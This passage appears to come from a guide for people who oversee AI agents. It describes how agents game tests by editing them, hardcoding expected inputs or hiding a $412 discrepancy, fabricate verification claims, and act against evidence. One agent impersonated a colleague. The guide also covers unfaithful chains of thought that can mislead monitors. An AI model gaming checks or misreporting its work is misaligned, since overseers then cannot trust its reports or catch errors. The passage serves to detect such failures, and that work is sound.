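This looks orderly, and it even begins with a backup. Someone who works with customer records would still send it back.

The steps are in the wrong order. The agent has to move the customer's orders before it deletes the customer. Otherwise, depending on how the company has set up the database, the deletion may remove the orders too or leave them without a customer.

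The plan also assumes that two records with the same name and address belong to one customer. They may belong to a father and son, or to two branches of a firm that need separate invoices. The newer record is not necessarily better either, since a customer may have typed it into a web form in a hurry.

The plan also has no step for checking that the backup works before the agent starts deleting, or for showing anyone a list of the supposed duplicates. Without that list, the overseer would be approving a rule without knowing which customers it affects.

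Finally, the overseer needs to identify what the company cannot undo. The company could reverse the deletion by restoring the whole database from the backup, but doing so next week would also erase everything staff had entered in the meantime. It cannot unsend the email, although a correction would probably be enough in this case.

Most people would recognise that deleting customers is risky. An overseer needs to understand databases to see the problem with the orders and know the customers to see the problem with the duplicates, and one person may not have both kinds of knowledge.

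IMDA suggests prompting the agent to summarise its understanding of the request and ask for clarification before it proceeds. This can reveal a false assumption, but the summary may leave it out. Overseers can also note the steps they expect before they read the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The notes give the overseer something to compare the plan with and make a missing step easier to notice.

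### A "read-only" backup command

The first step of that plan could well be a command like the one in IMDA's case study of Tencent's coding agent. Adapted to the customer database, it would read:

```
mysqldump -u root -p customers | gzip > /backups/customers_$(date +%F).sql.gz
```

The program mysqldump reads a MySQL database and writes out the instructions for rebuilding it. The vertical bar passes these to gzip, which compresses them, and the arrow saves the result in a file with the date in its name. The agent in IMDA's example calls this a full backup and a read-only operation. A database administrator would ask who can open the file and would have several other questions about the backup.

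**Could it overwrite an earlier backup?** Yes, because the filename contains the date but not the time. In Bash, a widely used shell, the arrow empties any existing file of the same name unless someone has turned on a setting that prevents this. If the agent makes a backup in the morning, deletes the wrong customers at noon and runs the same command in the afternoon, the afternoon file, which lacks those customers, replaces the only one that had them.

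A failed database backup can look like a success when the backup command sends mysqldump's output to gzip for compression. Programs return a number, called an exit code, to indicate whether they succeeded. When two programs are joined by a vertical bar, Bash normally reports only the exit code of the last one, in this case gzip. If mysqldump loses its connection halfway through, gzip can still compress the data it received and report success. An error message will usually appear on the screen, but software that checks only the exit code will miss it. With Bash's pipefail setting on, the whole command reports failure if either program fails.

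These two problems are worse together. Bash empties the old file before mysqldump produces any output, so a failed afternoon run can replace the morning's good backup with a useless one and still report success.

**Will it interrupt anyone's work?** By default, mysqldump locks the tables it is copying. Other programs can read them but generally have to wait to change them. That hardly matters for a small database at night, but it could stop customers at a busy online shop from placing orders. The option `--single-transaction` produces a consistent copy without those locks if the tables use InnoDB, MySQL's standard way of storing them.

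By default, mysqldump leaves out stored procedures and scheduled events, which are small programs kept inside some databases. A backup made this way may therefore be incomplete.

The administrator might also object to using root, an account with complete control over the database, when a backup needs far fewer permissions. They would add the time to the filename, turn on pipefail and avoid the locks. They would restore the copy to a spare database before letting the agent delete anything, because only a restore can show convincingly that a backup works.

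None of this requires knowledge of AI. Telling a non-specialist to read the explanation more carefully would not help much, because what it says about the data is largely true and the problem is what it omits. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, an incomplete explanation of this kind made participants more confident.

### Can AI help non-experts judge expert work?

The overseer could ask another AI system to explain the command, list the risks and suggest what to check. If that worked reliably, organisations could manage with far fewer specialists.

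Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Confirmation Bias*, a study presented at the AAAI conference. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated which was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimate. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online, without AI, before giving a final estimate.

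Half the participants also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to research to check its answer to each question. They got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 74 per cent for those without guidance, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done just as well by agreeing with it every time without doing any research.

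Participants' own research even made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many treated a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One participant, who found a legal question hard to understand, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research had some use, since participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but they rarely found enough evidence to overturn a wrong answer.

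Part of the problem was that many of GPT-4's suggestions were poor, and a specialist would have known which ones to ignore. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 per cent.

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest. Participants exchanged fewer messages with the model on questions they got right, which fits this account, although easy questions would also produce short conversations. If this explanation is correct, the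 human contribution came from what people already knew and would shrink as models learned to answer those questions too.

The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would surely write better guidance. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tried. An overseer who can run a test has a big advantage over someone searching the web about surgery. But a better model also makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder for a non-expert to find. An organisation that wants to rely on AI-assisted non-experts should check that these overseers do better than someone who accepts every answer.

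Experts can still misjudge a system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defences, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make even obvious errors. Trained people can also wrongly reject a system's output. When the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI just outside their own field, where they know enough to feel comfortable.

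### What to do when no expert is available

Many organisations will have agents doing work that the available overseer cannot judge. The simplest response is to pause the agent and send the case to someone who can. Organisations should decide beforehand which types of action need a specialist, because overseers will not always notice when they lack the expertise to judge one. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A rule such as "a database administrator approves every command that deletes or replaces data" applies even when the overseer feels confident.

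Routing causes delays, and people under pressure will look for ways around it. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. That is the right default for deleting customer records, but a poor one when waiting is dangerous, such as when an agent is trying to contain a cyberattack. The organisation needs a specialist on call for those cases.

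Specialists can also split the review. In the customer database example, an administrator could approve the backup and the order of the steps while a sales manager checked the list of duplicates. This uses each person's time well, but it can leave gaps, because each may assume that the other has considered what happens to the orders. One person should therefore be responsible for the whole plan and ask each specialist a specific question. "Are these 40 pairs of records really the same customers?" will get a more useful answer than "Does this look all right?"

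The organisation can also restrict the agent to actions that the available overseer can judge. For example, an agent without permission to delete records could mark suspected duplicates instead, so a mistake would waste some time but wouldn't destroy any data.

IMDA describes a more elaborate arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets out which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, which expenses are eligible and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The director needs expertise to set the limits, but applies it once a month instead of at every step. The limits cannot catch every mistake, since the agent could still pay two employees each other's salaries without exceeding the total.

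If none of these options is practical, the organisation should do the work without the agent or openly accept that nobody is checking it. Approval from someone who cannot judge the action adds little protection and makes the process look safer than it is. For high-risk systems in the European Union, such approval may also fail to meet the forthcoming legal duty to appoint competent overseers.

### How overseers lose their expertise

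People gain and keep domain expertise largely by doing the work, and organisations adopt agents so that people can do less of it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the resulting problem as an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when needed.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. People who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or notice that something is slightly off. When an agent seldom needs correcting, they also lose track of what it is doing, which makes intervention harder. Beginners may never develop these skills. Developers also often train models on human feedback. If that feedback includes approvals from overseers who have stopped checking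 properly, future models may become more likely to repeat the errors those overseers let through.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people using chatbots or other automated systems, so it doesn't establish how quickly overseers of agents lose their skills. The best experimental evidence is about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), as summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. Participants who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

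Because the assignment was random, the overall difference is good evidence that using AI reduced how much people learned. The finding about delegation is less certain if participants chose how to use the AI, since those who delegated may already have been less interested or less able. The experiment also doesn't show that experienced accountants will lose skills they already have. The more immediate concern is the trainee who would once have spent two years processing invoices and now spends them approving an agent's work. The company may not notice the gap in the trainee's expertise until its experienced accountants retire.

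IMDA recommends that employees maintain their tradecraft and foundational skills, and Mitchell and colleagues call for working practices that preserve domain skill. One way to do this is to have overseers regularly do some of the work themselves. An overseer of the payments agent could process one batch of invoices by hand each month before looking at what the agent did with the same batch. Trainees could do this more often and go through the differences with an experienced colleague. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. But it gives overseers regular experience of the work, and differences between the two versions may reveal errors that ordinary review missed.

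## Common agent errors and the checks that expose them

Overseers with domain expertise know what a correct refund, payment or backup looks like, but not necessarily where to look for a mistake in a long trace. They can start with the mistakes agents often make: deciding similar cases differently, applying outdated policies, ignoring evidence against their own assumptions, claiming work they haven't done, and passing tests without doing the task. This section focuses mostly on signs in the tool calls and results, because reasoning text is less reliable.

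### Like cases decided differently

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an agent can handle identical requests differently. For example, one customer with a broken kettle gets a refund, while the next, with the same kettle and kind of receipt, gets a voucher. Each decision may look reasonable by itself, so an overseer who sees one approval request at a time will rarely notice the difference.

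Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. A shop that uses this agent to handle eight identical claims therefore has about a 57 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90 per cent, but the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed is 43 per cent for the erratic agent and 90 per cent for the predictable one. An organisation can learn which tasks the predictable agent fails and send them to a person, but it can't do this with the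 erratic agent, which could fail on any task.

Agents fail partly at random and partly because some tasks are harder for them than others. *τ-bench* (2024) tested agents on customer service for a simulated shop. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and about 25 per cent on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

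Current models are far more capable than earlier ones, but they still can't be relied on to get hard work right every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for every model, so the figure reflects ability as well as consistency. Even with partial credit, the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged only 67.3 and 63.7 per cent. Toptal, the company behind the benchmark, chose the tasks for their difficulty, and full credit required meeting every criterion, so the models would probably be more consistent on routine work.

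Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The erratic agent above would score 0.64 and the predictable one 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so consistency can't replace accuracy as a measure.

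The same caution applies to running an agent several times and trusting the answer if the runs agree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models and found that consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers. But on the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 consistent results were wrong. A high error rate was inevitable, because the paper defined hard questions as those the models mostly got wrong. Even so, three of the four models did worse on these questions when they were consistent than when they weren't. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor guide on hard questions, where an overseer most needs help.

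Overseers can find inconsistent decisions most easily in an audit. They can sort past cases by the facts the rule depends on, such as the purchase date and the type of fault, and look for cases that match on those facts but have different outcomes. They can also change an irrelevant detail in a closed case, such as the customer's wording, and rerun the case in a test copy of the system, where no real money moves. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

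When overseers compare two runs, they should check the order of the steps and the arguments in each tool call, which are specific values such as an amount, an account number or a date. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated 19 tasks with six models and scored how similar the runs were. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average score of 0.87 out of 1, but the arguments scored only 0.69. Two payment runs could therefore follow the same steps and pay different amounts.

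An agent can also plan one thing and do another within a single run. Its plan might include comparing a supplier's bank details with last month's, but the trace goes straight from reading the invoice to making the payment. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of 95 failed runs. An overseer can catch these mismatches by looking for a tool call and a result for each planned step, and asking about any step that has neither.

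### Outdated or misapplied policies

An agent can pick up an old rule from the documents it searches, the notes it has kept, or its model's training data. A model trained on the policies of many shops may give a refund period of "30 days" without looking it up. In that case, no tool result in the trace contains the rule.

Many agents retrieve passages by their similarity to the question, so they can retrieve an old version of a policy as easily as the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this weakness on 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. It compared a memory system that kept every version of a fact with a more selective one. Both systems ranked the same statement first for every question. But when the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the models that read the results differed between the two systems by 29.5 percentage points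 for one model and 65.6 for another. The older statements further down the list had apparently misled the models. An overseer should therefore check everything the agent retrieved, including the dates, and not just the first result.

An agent may also retrieve the current rule and fail to apply it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents doing the harder tasks retrieved the latest value of a fact from memory in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026), which tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with a stored memory, found that a model may recognise that a memory is outdated and still not apply the update. Models were also easily misled by questions that took the old information for granted. The question "Is this customer within the 30-day window?" assumes that the 30-day rule applies, so it is better for an overseer to ask which rule applies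 to a purchase on that date and where the policy states it.

A genuine citation can also mislead. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a one-line note that an agent made from a source record. When a newer record replaces the source, the note stays the same and still correctly cites the old record. Only someone who opens the cited record and looks for a replacement will find the problem.

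*Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with stored experience of using a service successfully stopped checking whether it still worked the same way. Labelling the memories with the service's version helped little, because the agents didn't act on the labels. Making the agents read back the result of each change they made did help, but it took more than twice as many calls to the model. An overseer can check important changes in a similar way by opening the changed record.

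Sometimes an agent applies the right policy and reaches the right outcome but skips a required step. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, mentions an agent that processes a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The customer may well have been entitled to the return, in which case a check of the final database would find nothing wrong. The overseer has to check that the customer explicitly confirmed the return before the agent processed it.

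### A refund under the wrong rule

Suppose a shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 for purchases made on or after 1 March. On 23 March, an agent proposes two refunds and cites the 30-day rule for both.

| Date of purchase | Age on 23 March | Window that applies | Last day for a refund | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 24 days | 30 days | 29 March | Refund |
| 2 March | 21 days | 14 days | 16 March | Refuse |

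The agent is right about the February purchase but wrong about the March one. An overseer who only confirms that the 30-day policy exists will approve both answers. One who has heard that the window is now 14 days will reject both, raising a false alarm about the February purchase. To judge both correctly, the overseer needs the purchase dates, the date the new rule took effect and the wording that limits it to new purchases.

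The correct decisions also look odd side by side, because the older purchase qualifies and the newer one doesn't. An overseer looking for inconsistent treatment might wrongly change them. Two cases are alike only if they match on everything the rule depends on, which here includes whether the purchase was made before or after 1 March.

Most cases wouldn't reveal the mistake. A customer who bought something on 12 March is entitled to a refund on 23 March under either rule. On 23 March, the two rules give different answers only for purchases made from 1 to 8 March. An overseer who samples recent refunds at random might easily miss those dates, so it is better to deliberately test a purchase from that period.

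The timing of a check also matters. An agent that still applied the 30-day rule to everyone would make no wrong refund decisions until 16 March, because no new purchase would be more than 14 days old before then. An audit in the first two weeks would therefore miss the problem. An organisation that changes a policy should work out when the old and new rules will first produce different decisions, and schedule a check for that date.

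Cyber Sierra's questionnaire agent confused old and new versions of documents. IMDA adds that the agent also drew on a previous questionnaire whose answers relied on documents that had since expired. An overseer who checked only the questionnaire's date could miss this, because the questionnaire might be quite recent. They would have to trace the answer back to the original certificate or policy.

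Cyber Sierra also had a language model assess each answer, partly on whether it matched the retrieved evidence. This kind of check catches invented claims but misses an answer that accurately repeats an expired policy, because that answer matches the evidence. The company therefore organised its documents in a graph with their versions and expiry dates, so that fixed rules, rather than the agent's judgement, would select only current documents.

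That fix makes sense for certificates but not for the refund policy. If the shop removed the 30-day rule from the agent's documents on 1 March, the agent would wrongly refuse a refund to the customer who bought something on 27 February. The shop has to keep both rules until 30 March, when the last of the old purchases reaches 30 days, and label each with the purchases it covers.

### Evidence the agent had but did not use

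An agent may make an assumption early in a run and keep acting on it after a later result contradicts it. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, although two of the results it had received contained evidence of the mistake.

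Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents worked together on research questions or programming. In 68 of them (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

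These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents ignore evidence in ordinary work. Claude, a language model, annotated the traces, and the researchers had no comparable human annotations to check its work against. Claude also read the traces knowing that the runs had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise than it would be for an overseer who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. The percentages could change with human annotators, but an overseer can check any instance because each entry refers to a specific step in the trace.

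The original mistake typically came about 18 per cent of the way through the run, and its visible effects came much later. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, Claude found an earlier origin, usually a wrong assumption in the plan or the initial list of facts. An overseer who works backwards from the final answer may therefore stop before reaching the original mistake.

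It is better to write down the two or three facts the result depends on and search the tool results for each one. For a payment, these might be the supplier's name, the account number and the amount owed. If the bank's response shows that the account holder's name doesn't match, the overseer should stop the payment, however confident the final report sounds. The absence of an expected result can also be evidence, as when a colleague never replies to an urgent question.

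Overseers need to repeat the check after asking for a correction. An agent or an automatic check noticed something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the mistaken belief or faulty plan. Usually the agent changed its next step but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. For example, an agent with the wrong account number might respond to a failed payment by trying a different payment method. The overseer should check that the agent has corrected the account number and anything it derived from that number.

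Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude assess which safeguards could have caught each error. For 70 of the 95 runs, Claude listed an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents hadn't used. It listed human review for only 31. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the numbers are informed guesses. But an overseer can do much of the independent judge's work if the organisation gives them the tool results and time to read them.

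### Claims that the work is finished or verified

Agents write their final reports in much the same confident style whether or not the work is right. In 25 of the 95 failed runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a search result the agent never obtained or a check it never performed. In some cases, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of an access key, and the tool returned a success message. An overseer can catch many of these errors by looking for the tool call behind each claim. If an agent reports "I confirmed the balance with the bank" and the trace contains no request to the bank, the claim is unsupported.

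A more difficult case is an agent that checked its work, but not well enough. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They recreated the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official test on it and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

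The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 per cent of runs but detected only 61 per cent of the wrong ones. When a check indicated an error, the error was real 93 per cent of the time, but when it indicated none, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time. An overseer should therefore take an agent's report of a problem seriously and treat its report of success as weak evidence that the solution is correct.

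The figures for individual models show that a pass is less reliable when more of the work is wrong. GPT-5.5's first complete solution was right about half the time. Out of 100 such solutions, its checks would pass about 45 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so a pass would be correct about 64 per cent of the time. For the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, a pass would be correct only 30 per cent of the time, even though that model detected a larger share of its errors. So much of its work was wrong that the errors it missed outnumbered the correct solutions.

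These percentages describe the first complete solution, which agents often improved later. Average accuracy rose from 32 per cent for the first solution to 57 per cent for the last, and GPT-5.5's rose from 49 to 79 per cent, so the final reports were more dependable than the first checks. Newer models are likely to do better still. Language models also labelled the traces, and their labels matched human ones 77 to 87 per cent of the time in a trial on 20 traces that people had reviewed. The central result is still credible because the official tests, rather than these labels, determined which solutions were correct.

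Many checks revealed little because they weren't thorough. The study counted a check as successful even if the agent only confirmed that a file existed. Luo and colleagues give an example of a better check, in which an agent writes a script that waits until a database is ready. The script has to extract the database's name from its address. When the agent tried it on a realistic address, it got an error because the script had extracted the server's name and port number instead. A syntax check would not have revealed this. When an agent reports that it has tested something, the overseer should find out which requirement it tested and what result would have counted as a failure.

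Research agents make a different kind of unsupported claim, because they often have nothing they can run. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs in which agents answered difficult questions by searching the web. Human experts, with help from language models, divided the traces into segments and marked those containing a harmful error. They counted it as an error when the agent relied on something the evidence didn't support, but not when a search failed or the agent made a tentative guess.

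In the study, 97.3 per cent of the runs that ended in a wrong answer contained errors, as did 36.9 per cent of those that ended in a right one. The agents used 2025 models, so these rates may have fallen since, but where the errors occur is likely to change less. Only 2.9 per cent of search segments contained an error, compared with 60.5 per cent of those in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8 per cent of those in which it wrote the final answer. Overseers with little time should therefore skim the searches and closely read the segments where the agent chooses between candidates or writes its answer.

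In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of clues, including when the losing player had turned professional. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final. It then found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016, within the permitted range, and counted the clue as satisfied, even though Zhao had won that match. The date was correct and the source was real, so opening the link would not have exposed the error. The overseer would have had to reread the question to check which player the clue was about.

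The researchers sort the evidence for each claim into four groups, and overseers can do the same:

- Direct evidence establishes exactly what the claim needs.
- Weak evidence is related but leaves a gap, such as a search preview of a page that the agent never opened.
- Missing evidence means that nothing in the trace supports the claim.
- Conflicting evidence contradicts it.

The overseer can start by checking the claims that would change the answer if they were false. Software can give limited help with this. An automatic auditor built by Wang, Feng and colleagues was much better at finding errors than a language model that read the whole trace, but it correctly identified the first error in less than a quarter of runs.

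### Passing the test without doing the task

Organisations often tell an agent to treat a task as finished when a test passes. The test only approximates what they want, and an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the work. Training can encourage this if developers reward a model for passing tests, because the reward is the same however the model passes.

When Vrdoljak and colleagues built their benchmark, they wrote examples of cheating for 30 of the 100 tasks and confirmed that the grading software rejected them. The examples included editing the tests, writing code that recognises the test's specific inputs and returns the expected answers, and switching off the feature under test. On some tasks, an agent that altered the project's existing tests scored zero, however good the rest of its work was.

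Tests often leave room for this, even when nobody intends to cheat. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by OpenAI of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4 per cent of them. Tests in such benchmarks sometimes reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. The auditors had selected problems that models often failed, and their figure measures how often the tests or descriptions are faulty, not how often agents exploit the faults. But experts had already screened these tests, and most companies' own tests have had less scrutiny.

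The same thing can happen outside programming. Suppose the payments agent is allowed to close the month's accounts only when the totals balance, and they are $412 apart. The agent could look for the missing invoice. It could also record $412 under "miscellaneous", which would pass the test by making the totals balance but leave the invoice missing.

The typical sign is that, after a failed test, the agent edits the test, the expected result or a catch-all category instead of correcting the work. An overseer should look closely at what the agent did between the last failure and the first pass. If the change is unrelated to the cause of the failure, the pass is little evidence that the work is correct. Tests can be wrong, so some changes to them are legitimate, but the agent should ask for separate approval of those.

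The most direct check is to try a case that the agent has never seen. If the code merely recognises the test's inputs, a new input will expose it. For the accounts, the overseer could choose one supplier and add up the invoices by hand. The test itself is also worth checking. Vrdoljak and colleagues used a task only after the grading software had given full marks to a correct solution and none to the untouched project or to one in which only a comment had changed. Similarly, an overseer can run an organisation's test on work they know is unfinished. If that work passes, the test cannot show that the agent has finished.

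### What a failure label leaves out

Many labels for agent errors come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Wang, Wen and colleagues applied MAST to their 95 failed runs, using about three labels per run on average. They also recorded the stage of the work and the kind of information or system that each error first affected.

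| MAST label | Failed runs | Different places where the error began |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 49 | 11 |
| Incorrect verification | 44 | 8 |
| No or incomplete verification | 44 | 10 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 43 | 10 |
| Step repetition | 33 | 7 |
| Premature termination | 22 | 11 |

The labels overlap only loosely with the failure modes described above. For instance, an agent that applies an expired policy and one that skips a confirmation may both be disobeying their task specifications. A shared vocabulary is still useful for counting errors and comparing systems, but it is much less useful for helping an overseer decide what to inspect.

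The label "incorrect verification", for example, covers errors that need different checks. In the 44 runs with this label, the underlying error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a task passed incorrectly from one agent to another in six, a misread result in four and a faulty brief in two. Suppose the payments agent reports "Payment verified" but the payment is wrong. If the agent never contacted the bank, the overseer will find the error by looking for the missing tool call. If it contacted the bank about the wrong account, the overseer has to compare the account number in its request to the bank with the one on the invoice. If another agent gave it the wrong invoice, every call and result will agree, and the overseer can find the mistake only by checking the original request.

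People who label failures can even blame the wrong part of the system. In 26 of one system's 58 runs, the model provider's safety filter blocked a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the original labellers blamed a different agent from the one in charge. Retraining or correcting that agent would not have fixed the crash. Before overseers assess the reasoning behind an answer, they should confirm that an agent produced it.

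An organisation's list of common errors will be more useful if each entry includes a sign of the error and a check for it, so that overseers know what to do. For example, an entry for "outdated policy" could read, "The agent cites the 30-day refund rule for a purchase made after 1 March; compare the purchase date with the date the policy took effect." The entry can also be the basis for a practice case.

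### Why the list has to change with the agent

Different agents make different mistakes on the same work. In the research runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues studied, agents based on GPT-5 most often made their first error by relying on poor evidence, while those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro more often did so by mishandling the conditions in the question. First errors also followed a different pattern in each of the two agent frameworks (the software around the model) they tested. Wang, Wen and colleagues found an even larger contrast between two systems, with fabrication the original error in 39 per cent of one system's failed runs and 7 per cent of the other's. An overseer trained on the first system would spend a lot of time checking the second for fabrications, which rarely cause its failures.

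A model update is a reason to revise the list, and so is a new tool, a different set of documents or a longer memory. *Experience Rot* suggests that accumulating successful experience can itself make an agent stop checking. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes require a review, because a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. For overseers, a new refund policy should count as such a change even if the agent itself stays the same.

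One practical method is to keep a set of old cases with known answers, including some that earlier versions of the agent got wrong, and run each case several times after a change to the agent. Five correct runs make a frequent error unlikely but don't rule out a rarer one, because an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time would still pass all five about 59 per cent of the time. Somebody also has to read a sample of recent traces, since old cases can't reveal new kinds of error.

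To build their list of error types, Wang, Feng and colleagues first had language models describe in ordinary words why each marked error was wrong, without any list to choose from. They then grouped the descriptions into types, which they revised by hand. An experienced overseer can do the same on a small scale with 20 or 30 recent errors. If they start with last year's list, they will tend to fit new errors into old categories. They can check only occasionally for types of error that no longer appear, which leaves time for the new ones.

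## What a chain of thought can and cannot tell an overseer

Tool calls and results show an overseer what an agent did, but not why. If the payments agent writes "The bank details match last month's, so I'll pay" in its chain of thought, an overseer will naturally believe both that the details match and that the agent paid because they match. The overseer can check the first belief against the tool results but not the second, and the agent's sentence is weaker evidence for the second than it seems.

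Many researchers read chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

An overseer can rely on a chain of thought to explain an agent's behavior only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer or action. A faithful chain of thought can still contain a mistake. For example, an agent might apply an expired refund policy and write that it is applying that policy. That record is very useful to an overseer. Sensible reasoning that had little to do with the action is much harder to deal with.

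### How the text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs a large calculation over everything it has been given, including the request and tool results, and everything it has written so far. It produces both the chain of thought and the tool call that follows it in this way.

An agent's chain of thought can affect its actions. Once the agent has written down a subtotal, for example, it can use that figure later instead of working it out again. But the chain does not show the computation that produces each token. A remark in an email can influence a tool call through that computation, even if the chain never mentions the email.

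Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' chains or reworded them, then checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same after an error is added, it probably didn't depend much on the chain. The models' answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the trend may not have continued, but an overseer still can't assume that an agent used the reasoning it wrote.

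A model may also choose its answer before it writes most of its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues, who measured activity inside models and found that the models often settled on an answer early and kept writing. In such cases, the model would appear to an overseer to be weighing options when it had already chosen one.

Training does little to prevent this. Developers often reward a model for its answer, not for an accurate account of how it got there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained with this kind of reward alone, mixed languages in its chains and wrote text that was hard to read. Young suggests that models may similarly learn to leave awkward facts out of their answers without intending to deceive. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat every omission as a lie.

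Developers can also design models to do more of their calculation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped Transformer, which repeats part of the internal calculation before the model writes its next token. The design alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Their concern did not depend on Astra itself being harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

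### The hint experiment

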